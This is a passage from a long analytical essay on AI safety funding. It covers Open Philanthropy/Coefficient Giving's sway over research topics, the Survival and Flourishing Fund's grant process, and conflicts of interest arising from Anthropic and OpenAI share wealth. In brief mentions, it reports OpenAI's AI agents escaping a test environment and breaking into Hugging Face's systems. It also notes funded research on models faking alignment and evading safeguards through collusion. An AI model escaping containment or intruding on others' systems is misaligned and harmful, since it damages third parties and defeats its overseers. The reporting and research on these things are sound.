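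Karnofsky has also joined Anthropic. Before he did, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked how he would handle his wife's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. He answered that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80 per cent of her Anthropic shares to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. He said he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict and might have to limit his role in work on safety standards. His answer was candid, but the reader had also pointed out that Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures about its grants in 2017, the year of the OpenAI grant.

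In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible. He thinks most of the companies want to race and are not just waiting for one another to slow down, so if Anthropic stopped, the others would eagerly take its place. This is a plausible description of the race today, but a much weaker defence of what people did before ChatGPT. Few companies were then trying to build models like it, and, as Ngo points out, many of the likely competitors employed safety researchers who were making the same argument about each other.

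Ngo wrote in August 2026 that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to compete at the frontier. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, did so the next month. Newport reports in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent.

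### What nobody can settle

Whether effective altruists made the race worse depends on what OpenAI would have done without them. It might have built large models more slowly, or at the same speed with fewer people asking whether they were safe. The most useful records would be those of OpenAI's board between 2017 and 2021, but they could show only what Karnofsky argued for, not what the other directors would have decided without him.

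Weighing the movement's harms against its benefits is just as difficult. Critics who blame it for the companies' existence must, by the same reasoning, credit it with getting the companies' leaders to talk about extinction and with much of the research that might prevent it. Nobody can say how many months of lost time these benefits make up for, partly because it is unclear how well anyone would have used those months, since researchers in 2019 had no models like today's to study. Anthropic had a version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back, which Ngo credits the company for, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

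Tallinn, who has funded both AI companies and attempts to restrain them, told Ellen that "sign uncertainty sucks". He meant not knowing whether a grant does good or harm, and said his grant advisers argue about it in every round.

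## Does a dominant donor change what gets researched?

A donor that supplies more than half of a field's grants almost certainly affects what the field studies. It is harder to tell how much of the research it funds would have been done anyway. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, could change research in four ways. It can invite proposals on particular topics, or stop funding a topic. Applicants may keep quiet about ideas and criticisms they expect it to dislike, even if nobody has asked them to. Other donors may also follow its judgement, so that a project it turns down can't find funding elsewhere.

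The evidence on funding withdrawals and calls for proposals is fairly good because both leave public records. Self-censorship leaves almost none, and deference among donors is easy to confuse with independent decisions to support the same group.

### Asking for particular topics

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a 2024 forum post by someone outside Open Philanthropy, estimated what the foundation's technical grants paid for. The author took the foundation's list of AI grants, removed those for policy and sorted the rest by topic, usually from the grant's name alone. Open Philanthropy had made $28 million of technical grants so far that year, and 68 per cent of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do and how they behave. The remaining 32 per cent went to all other topics, including research on how models work internally and how to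 give them the right values.

Spending on these other topics had also fallen, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The author worried that evaluations would reveal when dangerous systems had arrived but would not stop anyone from building them.

The 68 per cent figure is uncertain. The author admits to errors in sorting the grants and made the count before the year ended. Coefficient Giving later put its technical safety team's total for 2024 at $46 million. If the two counts cover the same kind of grant, evaluations received at least the $19 million already counted, or 41 per cent of the full year's total. Their share would be about 80 per cent if all the later grants went to evaluations. A reader commenting on *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* also pointed out that the count left out a lot of technical training paid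 for by another Open Philanthropy team.

The exact size of the share is unclear, but an Open Philanthropy grantmaker explained why it was large, replying that many of the past year's technical grants were for evaluations and had come through a call for proposals on that subject. Researchers were proposing benchmarks because the field's largest donor had asked for them. Another commenter thought this was a mistake, since government AI safety institutes were already concentrating on evaluations. But the institutes also need tests built by others. Open Philanthropy had funded Cybench, a Stanford test of hacking skills that evaluators now often use before a model's release.

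The next call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, was much broader. It closed in April 2025 and offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, with grants typically ranging from $50,000 to $5 million. The foundation starred eight areas it was especially eager to fund. These included experiments on models that pretend to share their developers' aims during training, and tests of whether safeguards hold when models work together to evade them.

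Open Philanthropy used a dagger to mark three areas where proposals faced a high bar: new designs for more transparent models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people. It advised applicants choosing between areas to avoid these and ideally pick one marked with a star. Yet in the same document, it warned that every approach then under discussion might fail for such systems, which is a good reason to want new ones. Open Philanthropy may have set the high bar only because speculative proposals are difficult to judge. Still, its advice gave researchers with both a conventional idea and a strange one a reason to submit the conventional one.

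Open Philanthropy called its list of topics "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not claim that they were the most important ones. The list therefore depended partly on whom the foundation had hired and which advisers it had consulted.

The evidence on how far such a call changes what people research is better in medicine than in AI. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics, and found that it took a substantial amount to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. The analogy to AI safety is imperfect, because an established biologist has a laboratory and a reputation to protect, while many applicants for AI safety grants are just starting out and have less to give up. Open Philanthropy's call invited people who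 had "barely thought about" the topics and offered new professors money to set up their labs. A grant that early in a career could influence a researcher's choice of topic for years.

### Leaving topics

In 2024 Alexander Berger, who then led Open Philanthropy, announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that Good Ventures would stop funding a handful of smaller areas and, by default, not enter new ones for the time being. Good Ventures had always made the final payments, and until then had rarely turned down what Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. The foundation had already told the grantees who lost support, and Berger apologised to them in the announcement.

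Nobody published a full list of the areas. Berger gave the example of research on whether "digital minds", AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own, deserve moral consideration. His staff had been thinking of entering this field. A commenter added wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Moskovitz also made clear that he no longer wanted to support much of the rationalist community around LessWrong, which he thought was too accommodating of fringe opinions. Later, a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy", but said the boundary was fuzzy.

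The areas Good Ventures left had received less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving. Habryka put that giving at about $600 million, so the withdrawal removed at most about $30 million a year, some of which had gone to animals and other causes. That sum is small for Good Ventures but close to SFF's total giving in 2025. This estimate excludes fields that Good Ventures declined to enter, such as digital minds, where researchers had hoped for money and never received it.

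Moskovitz said he still thought the abandoned work was valuable in expectation. He objected when people attributed the decision to public relations, and said he was short of energy, attention and political influence as well as worried about his reputation. He had found that the public held him responsible for whatever his grantees did later. In 2019, he and Tuna had supported a group that went on to back a controversial San Francisco district attorney, whom Moskovitz had not voted for. He was willing to accept this kind of trouble for work he strongly believed in, but not for insect welfare, and he hoped someone who cared more about it would take over.

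Other donors took up some of the work. Longview has run a private fund for digital minds, although Manifund found in November 2026 that the fund no longer had a working web page. Macroscopic lists AI welfare among its main interests. Neither publishes what it spends on the subject, so it is unclear whether they replaced the money that Good Ventures might have given.

Open Philanthropy looked for other donors to fund right-leaning policy groups. The grantmaker on its governance team said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for such groups, but that there were too few good projects. Habryka did not believe this. He thought the foundation had not met most of the people who could do the work, partly because of its own earlier choices. Both could be right, since people are unlikely to start an organisation if they believe its main potential donor has ruled out the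 area.

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures would again consider funding research on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term prospects. The update did not mention wild animals or invertebrates. Open Philanthropy did not think the change was very important, because by then it was working with more donors.

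The reopening was only partial. The next day, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, appealed for more funders and gave conservative policy groups as an example of worthwhile projects that might not suit Good Ventures.

An AI policy group planning its budget during those roughly sixteen months had to guess what the largest donor would accept. In the announcement, Berger had called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes.

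### What people leave unsaid

Moskovitz spent hours answering critics, especially Habryka, in the comments on Berger's announcement. The forum now shows his comments as anonymous, but people who replied called the writer Dustin, and the writer discussed his own vote on Open Philanthropy's board.

Habryka told Moskovitz that his decisions were discouraging Open Philanthropy's own staff. "There is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions," Moskovitz replied, adding that he had not intended one and would try to reduce it. Habryka offered to report further examples.

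The admission is less conclusive than it sounds. Moskovitz was accepting Habryka's account, explaining that he did not work in the office and trusted Habryka's impression of the staff more than his own. Habryka had a grievance, because he had lost funding from Open Philanthropy, and he said in the same discussion that its grants as a whole were "quite bad for the world". The remark was also about the foundation's staff, so it does not establish that researchers were censoring themselves.

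Elsewhere in the discussion, Habryka predicted that staff, if surveyed, would say they could no longer make a non-trivial part of their most valuable grants. The reply, apparently from Berger, conceded that the part was non-trivial but disagreed with Habryka's description of the change as huge. If the head of the foundation agreed that it was non-trivial, the donor's preferences were overriding his own advisers' judgement about which work would do the most good.

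The evidence about grantees is mostly anecdotal. One adviser to large donors has described strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Any sensible organisation asks this about its main funder, and it is hard to say when prudence becomes self-censorship. Habryka suspected that applicants could lose a grant for criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures, more so than for criticising Open Philanthropy, but he did not name anyone this had happened to.

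A related suspicion was that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees were afraid to criticise AI companies. The foundation's governance grantmaker responded with a collection of their public criticisms, but two of the people quoted turned out to be journalists at a publication the foundation had never funded. The other statements are still evidence against a general rule of silence, though they can't show whether other people withheld criticism.

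Moskovitz's response to criticism may have made it harder for applicants to guess what he would fund. He declined to explain particular decisions because he expected people to use the details to attack him, writing, "So I'll choose to be less legible instead." His wish for fewer arguments is understandable, but applicants who do not know the limits will probably stay well inside them.

### Whether other donors follow

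Habryka also accused Open Philanthropy of discouraging rival ways of giving money. He had worked on SFF's grant process and then on Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to let donors besides Tallinn use a similar process. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund either and had several times discouraged him from working on them. After six months of delays, he said, it told him, before asking what Lightspeed would cost, that it would support only LessWrong among his organisation's projects. He largely stopped working on Lightspeed.

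His evidence for the discouragement came mostly from conversations with the foundation's staff and people close to them, and he conceded that leaving these projects to Tallinn was "not a crazy decision". He had asked for money to build and run the scheme, not money to give away. Another participant had doubted that a fund supported by Open Philanthropy could be independent of it. But a small sum for software might have brought in new donors with no obligation to Open Philanthropy.

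Moskovitz did not dispute the story. He said he was sorry if the foundation had dissuaded Habryka, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. When FTX appeared, he had felt the field was gaining more large donors, and after FTX collapsed he became preoccupied with finding others.

Two years later he helped pay for Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had wanted to build, and tentatively agreed to put in $10 million over its first year if the first round went well. Donors can join without committing money in advance, share the cost of a project and defer to evaluators they trust. The 2024 decision may have had a chilling effect, but Habryka, the donor's fiercest critic in that discussion, is now one of the evaluators and advises on some of his money.

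It is hard to tell whether donors other than Moskovitz simply follow Coefficient Giving. Its staff advise more than twenty of them on AI safety. But when Habryka argued with the governance grantmaker, both seemed to assume that outside funders turned down most of the grants Open Philanthropy suggested to them. If so, those funders were not simply approving its choices, and for groups that Good Ventures would not support, a recommendation to another funder was worth much less than one to Good Ventures had been.

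Lists of grants do not show whether a dominant donor changes what gets researched. In 2025 Tallinn supported MATS, RAND's technology centre and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, all of which also received money from Open Philanthropy or its successor. He may have taken that support as a sign of quality, or his evaluators may have reached the same view independently. He also gave some money on terms meant to reduce reliance on any one source. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended would be paid only if the recipient raised money elsewhere.

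### Three evaluators and $31 million

SFF's process is a useful comparison because it separates the people who own the money from the people who judge the projects. Each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar given to an applicant would do. The funder similarly estimates the value of letting each evaluator direct additional dollars. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the decisions among the evaluators and calculates the grants. The funder can adjust the amounts at the end.

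In 2026 the process had three tracks, and the results looked nothing like the forecast.

| Source of recommendation | Evaluators | Expected ($ million) | Recommended ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 6 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom track | 3 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness track | 3 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Average of all evaluators' estimates | – | – | 10.40 |

The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* explains that evaluators in every track could consider every eligible application. The total therefore shows who recommended the money but does not establish that SFF found a great deal of research on AI and freedom.

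This was already clear in the 2025 round. The three Freedom evaluators recommended $13.99 million, again compared with a forecast of $2 million to $4 million. Applications aimed at freedom alone received only $1.11 million from all evaluators combined, and those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million. More than half of the round's money went to applications aimed at neither.

The evaluators also disagreed sharply. In 2025 MIRI was due to receive $1,607,000, of which the three Freedom evaluators accounted for $1,561,000 and the six Main evaluators for $46,000. The Main track accounted for $1,423,000 of the $1.5 million that SecureDNA received, and Freedom for $77,000. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because an evaluator who sees that a colleague has already met a group's needs has less reason to add money. Even so, MIRI might have received far less if three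 of the twelve evaluators had been different people.

The 2026 totals average about $10.4 million per Freedom evaluator and $2.2 million per Main evaluator. This is most likely because Tallinn and Moskovitz gave the Freedom evaluators' judgement much more weight than SFF had expected, though the final adjustments may also have contributed. A panel gives more people a say, but the donors still decide how much weight each evaluator's judgement gets.

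Survival and Flourishing Corp., which runs the process, also had influence at the end, when it did not pass on some applications that evaluators had recommended. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the round had caused confusion and a backlash from some evaluators. The company said it did not want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

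It also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The panel had no veto, although earlier messages had wrongly suggested it did. At least three of its four named members, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had received SFF recommendations the year before. Experts in a small field will often be grantees of the same fund, but this lets some grantees advise on whether others get funded.

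SFF publicly withdrew one recommendation it had already announced, for a grant to the researcher John Wentworth, because of public statements he had made that it called contrary to its values. Its funders cancelled the rest of the grant. Like Moskovitz in 2024, they did not want to fund someone whose public conduct they objected to. Anyone who applies in 2027 will know that scrutiny continues after an application succeeds.

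Coefficient Giving gives similar power to fewer people. Its grants now usually need approval from the grantmaker who investigated the project and one other person. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. That is about as much as the three Freedom evaluators recommended combined. One new employee's interests could therefore matter as much to researchers as an entire SFF track.

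### Why a donor should steer

Coefficient Giving is open about having preferences. Its September 2026 post on its expansion says that its staff's job includes helping to create organisations that ought to exist but do not. It encourages existing grantees to make bigger plans, and its programme for new founders lists projects it wants someone to start. A foundation that funded every competent proposal equally would give up its main advantage over a lottery, which is its staff's ability to look for important work that nobody has proposed.

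This defence is strong. Safety research grew so slowly before ChatGPT that a donor who waited for universities to set the topics might have waited a long time. Researchers also remain free to refuse, and a funder that issues a call for proposals at least states openly what it wants. Moskovitz also raised his own responsibility as a donor. He did not want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed, and no theory of research funding obliges him to pay for one.

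A single large donor may prevent some harm. If many funders act independently, a dangerous project needs money from only the most optimistic of them, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. This matters in AI safety, where people still argue over whether early investments in Anthropic did more good or harm. But a single donor can also make a harmful grant, as critics think Open Philanthropy did with OpenAI, and then there is no funder of similar size to judge differently or offset the mistake. A few large funders who shared their assessments would keep much of the protection against dangerous projects and still support a wider range of research than one donor would.

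Coefficient Giving accepts that its judgement needs correcting. The October 2025 appeal gives an example: the foundation was slow to act on its view that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that AISTOF had been funding such research independently. This fits the fall in technical grants after 2022, but AISTOF could not have filled the whole gap. By Manifund's estimates, AISTOF had given only about $7 million before 2025, while Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical work other than evaluations was due to fall by about $51 million between 2022 and 2024.

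The appeal also claims that donors who ask Coefficient Giving for advice can usually do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures does with the last dollars it gives to AI safety. This is the foundation's own estimate, and it was trying to attract donors. If the estimate is even roughly right, it implies that a lot of excellent work was going unfunded because of who the main donor was. Only part of this gap came from Good Ventures' choices, since a European policy group, for example, needs European donors to be credible even if an American donor is willing to fund it.

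The evidence is fairly strong that dominant donors changed which topics were funded. Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals changed what it paid for, and Good Ventures' withdrawal changed which projects could count on support. The evidence that researchers did different work as a result is weaker, since some would have studied the same things for another employer or without a grant.

### Data that would help

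Open Philanthropy's 2025 call would make a good natural experiment. Every applicant first submitted a 300-word project description, so the foundation should have a record of what each wanted to study before it made a decision. A researcher with access to these records could make the same near-miss comparison that would suit MATS, and follow the applicants' publications for three or four years. If the rejected applicants mostly continued their projects, the money affected the pace of research more than its direction. If they moved to the starred topics or left the field, the donor had changed what people studied.

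The comparison would miss anyone who read the list of topics and never applied. Someone other than the funder could look for them by anonymously surveying researchers, including those who had never had a grant, about which projects they had dropped and why. Digital minds offers another test, because Good Ventures ruled out funding the subject in 2024 and allowed it again the following year. If Good Ventures' decisions affect what gets researched, the number of people working on digital minds should have grown more slowly during the exclusion than in similar subjects that kept their funding, and then caught up.

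Deference would be the easiest to check, because Coefficient Giving must know which grants it recommended to other donors after Good Ventures declined them, and which of those they funded. It could publish the totals by topic without naming applicants.

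## Can AI safety groups be independent of AI company wealth?

Some AI safety groups test companies' models, investigate their accidents or report on them in the press. Most of the philanthropic money for this work has come from Facebook shares. Much of the future money will probably come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, so the groups may come to depend on the success of the companies they watch. Critics say they already do, through Dustin Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic.

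### What the founders' pledge is worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed at $97.17 that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

In March, Transformer estimated that the pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 per cent of their wealth would come to $37.8 billion, or about $5.4 billion each. It used Forbes's estimate that each founder owned about 1.8 per cent of the company, and the $380 billion valuation from a private funding round in February. Scaled to the $1.5 trillion valuation in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the total would be about $149 billion.

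That is too high, because the founders own less than Forbes estimated. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports their holdings from the company's stock market filing. Each founder has between 232 million and 244 million shares, about 1.4 per cent of the company, and together they have 1.686 billion. At the flotation price of $83, their shares are worth $139.9 billion. Eighty per cent of that is $111.9 billion, about three times Transformer's estimate.

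The table repeats the calculation at two other prices. It also shows the value of the 846.8 million shares (5 per cent of the company) that Anthropic has set aside for a new Public Benefit Fund.

| Share price | Founders' shares ($ billion) | 80 per cent of them ($ billion) | Public Benefit Fund ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (private round, spring 2026) | 99.3 | 79.4 | 49.9 |
| $83.00 (flotation price) | 139.9 | 111.9 | 70.3 |
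| $97.17 (close on the first day) | 163.8 | 131.0 | 82.3 |

These figures assume that the founders still own all the shares listed in the filing, that they will keep their pledge in full, and that the share price will be the same when they give. The first assumption may already be wrong, because the filing named all seven founders as sellers in the flotation and left the amounts blank. Each $10 change in the share price changes the value of the pledge by about $13.5 billion. The figures also exclude the cost of exercising the founders' stock options, which make up less than 1 per cent of the total.

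The sum does not depend on the value of the whole company, which differs between news reports. For the close of the first day, ABC News gives roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives $1.3 trillion. The higher figure implies about 18 billion shares, which is close to the June total (including all options and convertible notes) plus the shares on offer. The lower figure implies 13.4 billion shares and probably leaves out those that Anthropic has not yet issued.

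At $83 a share, the founders' pledge is worth about sixty times what Manifund expects the main AI safety funders to give in 2026. Most of it may go to other causes, but a tenth of it, spread over ten years, would give AI safety about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026.

Anthropic's staff could also become large donors. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company offered to match early employees' donations three to one, and that it says about half its workforce takes part in donation matching. Staff will probably give some of this money on effective altruist advice. Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google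 DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

The money may come slowly. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly or not at all in the early years, because they are busy and deciding what to support takes time.

### Which promises are binding

The founders' pledges are not legally binding. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Anthropic describes them in its filing as voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing and recipients open. Dario Amodei has already put about 2 per cent of his stake into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity whose donor recommends where the money goes. These 4.6 million shares are worth about $382 million at the flotation price. He no longer owns them, but he still votes them.

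A founder who gives away a fortune can still help run the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's seven founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each founder could give away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares and keep a say in how those votes are cast. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, limits the founders' power by electing a majority of the board. Even so, a founder who gave most of their shares to a safety group would still have a large say over the company that the group assesses.

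Anthropic's own 5 per cent is a firmer commitment, but Anthropic keeps control of it. *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, notes that the plan announced on 18 October depended on shareholders' approval. Lichtenberg's account of the filing eight days later suggests the shares were in the fund by then. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity. Anthropic has ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political gifts, and has named the effects of AI on workers as a possible use. It also says much of its safety research will stay inside the company, so outside safety groups may receive little of this money.

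The OpenAI Foundation has made no comparable pledge because it already owns its shares. It holds 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake that Olson puts at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion. As a nonprofit, the foundation must use this wealth for its charitable purposes, but it can choose how fast to spend the money. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, mostly outside AI safety.

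A safety group that took the foundation's money would have a funder with unusual power over OpenAI, since the foundation appoints the company's board. According to Manifund, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the team that makes the foundation's AI resilience grants, and the foundation has no application route for AI safety work. Without a published list of grants, outsiders cannot check whether it funds anyone who assesses OpenAI. Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest donor, told Semafor in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that his organization and the foundation overlap a good deal in what they fund and try to share notes.

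### The alleged funding loop

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a commentator on X, called for Congress to investigate what he called Anthropic's "regulatory capture machine". Bass (2026) claimed that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where they were worth more than $7 billion and made up most of the portfolio. By his account, this money supports METR, which assesses Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalism about AI. He argued that both groups therefore depend financially on Anthropic's success and cannot judge the company fairly. Bass added that warnings about AI make Anthropic's models look more powerful and encourage regulation that benefits the company.

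A better source supports only part of the claim about the shares. On the day of the flotation, the New York Times reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The article, which Jacobine quotes in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), says only that the stake would now be worth "billions of dollars". The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Good Ventures is the obvious candidate, but nobody has confirmed it.

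Anthropic's filing is unlikely to settle the question, because a prospectus normally names outside shareholders only if they own more than 5 per cent or are selling. Bass's highest figure, $7.7 billion, would be about 131 million shares if he used the private price of $58.90. Those shares would be only 0.8 per cent of the company, though worth $10.9 billion at the flotation price. Good Ventures' tax returns should be more useful, because American private foundations have to list their investments.

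Good Ventures is acting as if it expects to have more money. On 30 November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations over three years. Reid wrote that they expected much more philanthropic money in the coming years, from Good Ventures and from others. A large Anthropic holding would explain this, but so would other gains or a decision to spend existing money faster.

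The next step in the loop is well established, since Good Ventures supplies most of Coefficient Giving's budget. Coefficient Giving supports some groups that measure or report on AI companies, including Epoch AI and Transformer. METR, Bass's main example, told Transformer that it has turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality" and has generally worked under tighter limits than its stated rule. That does not rule out money from Coefficient Giving, but Bass's claim that METR depends on Anthropic's success needs better evidence than his post provides.

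Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI is a clearer example of a grantee examining a company. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called in Redwood and METR. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025.

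If Good Ventures does hold the shares, a donor with billions of dollars in Anthropic was paying for part of an investigation into Anthropic's main rival. The investigators could then be tempted to treat OpenAI too harshly, as well as to treat Anthropic too gently. But OpenAI chose the investigators, so it evidently did not expect them to be unfair.

Tallinn is a better-documented case of the loop than Moskovitz. He led Anthropic's first funding round, says he spends the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety, and supported the Tarbell Center in 2025. He also funded MIRI that year, although its co-founder Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, which would severely hurt Anthropic's shareholders. It is unclear how many Anthropic shares Tallinn still owns.

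Although Moskovitz was once a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, he told the New York Times that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". The nonprofit holding his shares could lose a great deal of money if they did. Moving the shares there removed his personal reason to want a high price, but it may have created an institutional one, because the budget of whatever the nonprofit supports now rises and falls with Anthropic's value.

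This effect on budgets is a more serious worry than grantees secretly protecting a share price. If a critical report cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth, a foundation with a $10.9 billion holding would lose about $1.1 billion, but the group that wrote the report would lose money only if the foundation later reduced its grants. A general crash in AI shares would affect all such groups at once. TNW argues that money for scrutiny would then shrink just as the case for it grew stronger.

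The first half of that argument is plausible, since much the same thing happened in 2022 when FTX failed and Meta's shares fell. The second half is doubtful, because a crash might also leave AI companies with less money to train dangerous models.

### Rules about who may give

Several groups have tried to protect themselves by refusing certain donors. The table shows their rules as Transformer and Manifund report them.

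| Group | AI companies | Executives | Other employees | Outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses those it works with directly on major risk decisions | Not mentioned |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses | Refuses for now | Refuses for now | Not mentioned |
| Astralis Foundation | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Not mentioned |

METR's stated rule would let it accept a gift from an Anthropic engineer it had never worked with, even if the engineer owned shares worth tens of millions of dollars. METR may turn down such gifts in practice, but outsiders can't check whether it does. The rule also leaves unclear whether the OpenAI Foundation counts as an AI company, since the foundation is legally a charity but controls an AI company.

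Tarbell has a stricter rule on employees, but it applies only "currently", so Tarbell could change it just as Anthropic's staff become rich enough to make a difference. The rule also doesn't cover investors who have never worked for an AI company, which is why Tarbell could accept Tallinn's support without breaking it.

Astralis also refuses money from governments and political parties active in AI policy. Its wide mix of donors protects it too, because it can survive losing any one of them. Its rule, like the others, does not mention former employees, so someone could leave Anthropic with a fortune in shares and donate the next day.

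An assessor that would refuse a direct gift from an Anthropic executive could still receive the money, perhaps without knowing it, if the executive gave to a fund at Coefficient Giving or Longview and the fund passed it on. The executive would have less influence than with a direct gift, because the intermediary's staff would choose the recipient. This route may become more common, because Coefficient Giving is expanding its advice service for very wealthy donors and on 30 October appointed Joe Huston to run it.

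Many groups have looser rules or none. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer checked in March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees. A donation policy may also not cover every form of company money. For example, Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits, so a group that refused Anthropic's donations could still host a fellow whose salary Anthropic paid.

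Since February, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous models, has recommended that leading AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims. The policy requires these bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. This rules out a reviewer that owns Anthropic shares, but perhaps not one whose main donor does. Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company.

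### What Coefficient Giving's equity policy covers

Coefficient Giving sometimes buys a stake in a for-profit company that does safety work instead of making a grant. On 22 October 2026 it announced that its standard practice will be to donate any shares it receives from investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in these companies. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent".

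This is a stronger safeguard than disclosure because it removes the financial interest. It also covers a lot of money, since Coefficient Giving expects to have put hundreds of millions of dollars into such companies by the end of 2027.

But the policy applies "going forward", to shares that Coefficient Giving receives from its own investments. Moskovitz and Tuna personally invested in Anthropic in 2021 and moved that stake to the unnamed nonprofit more than a year before the policy existed. The published wording doesn't cover those shares. If Good Ventures holds them, the policy addresses only the smaller conflict of interest.

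Applying the same rule to the Anthropic shares would be awkward but possible. The Against Malaria Foundation says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, so it could not spend a $10.9 billion stake in that time, but several charities outside AI could share it. Good Ventures or the unnamed nonprofit could also sell the shares gradually and invest the proceeds outside AI. Selling would end the financial interest while keeping the money, but it would give up any future gains, which a donor who expects AI to transform the economy might badly want to keep.

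Even for new investments, the separation is incomplete. Good Ventures already gives heavily to malaria charities. If shares in an AI company made the Against Malaria Foundation rich, Good Ventures could cut its own malaria grants and spend the difference on AI safety, so it would still benefit from the company's success. This incentive is weak, and Good Ventures' large new commitments to malaria suggest it has no such plan. The words "by default" also allow exceptions, and the policy would be more convincing if Coefficient Giving promised to publish every exception.

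### Paying one's own overseers

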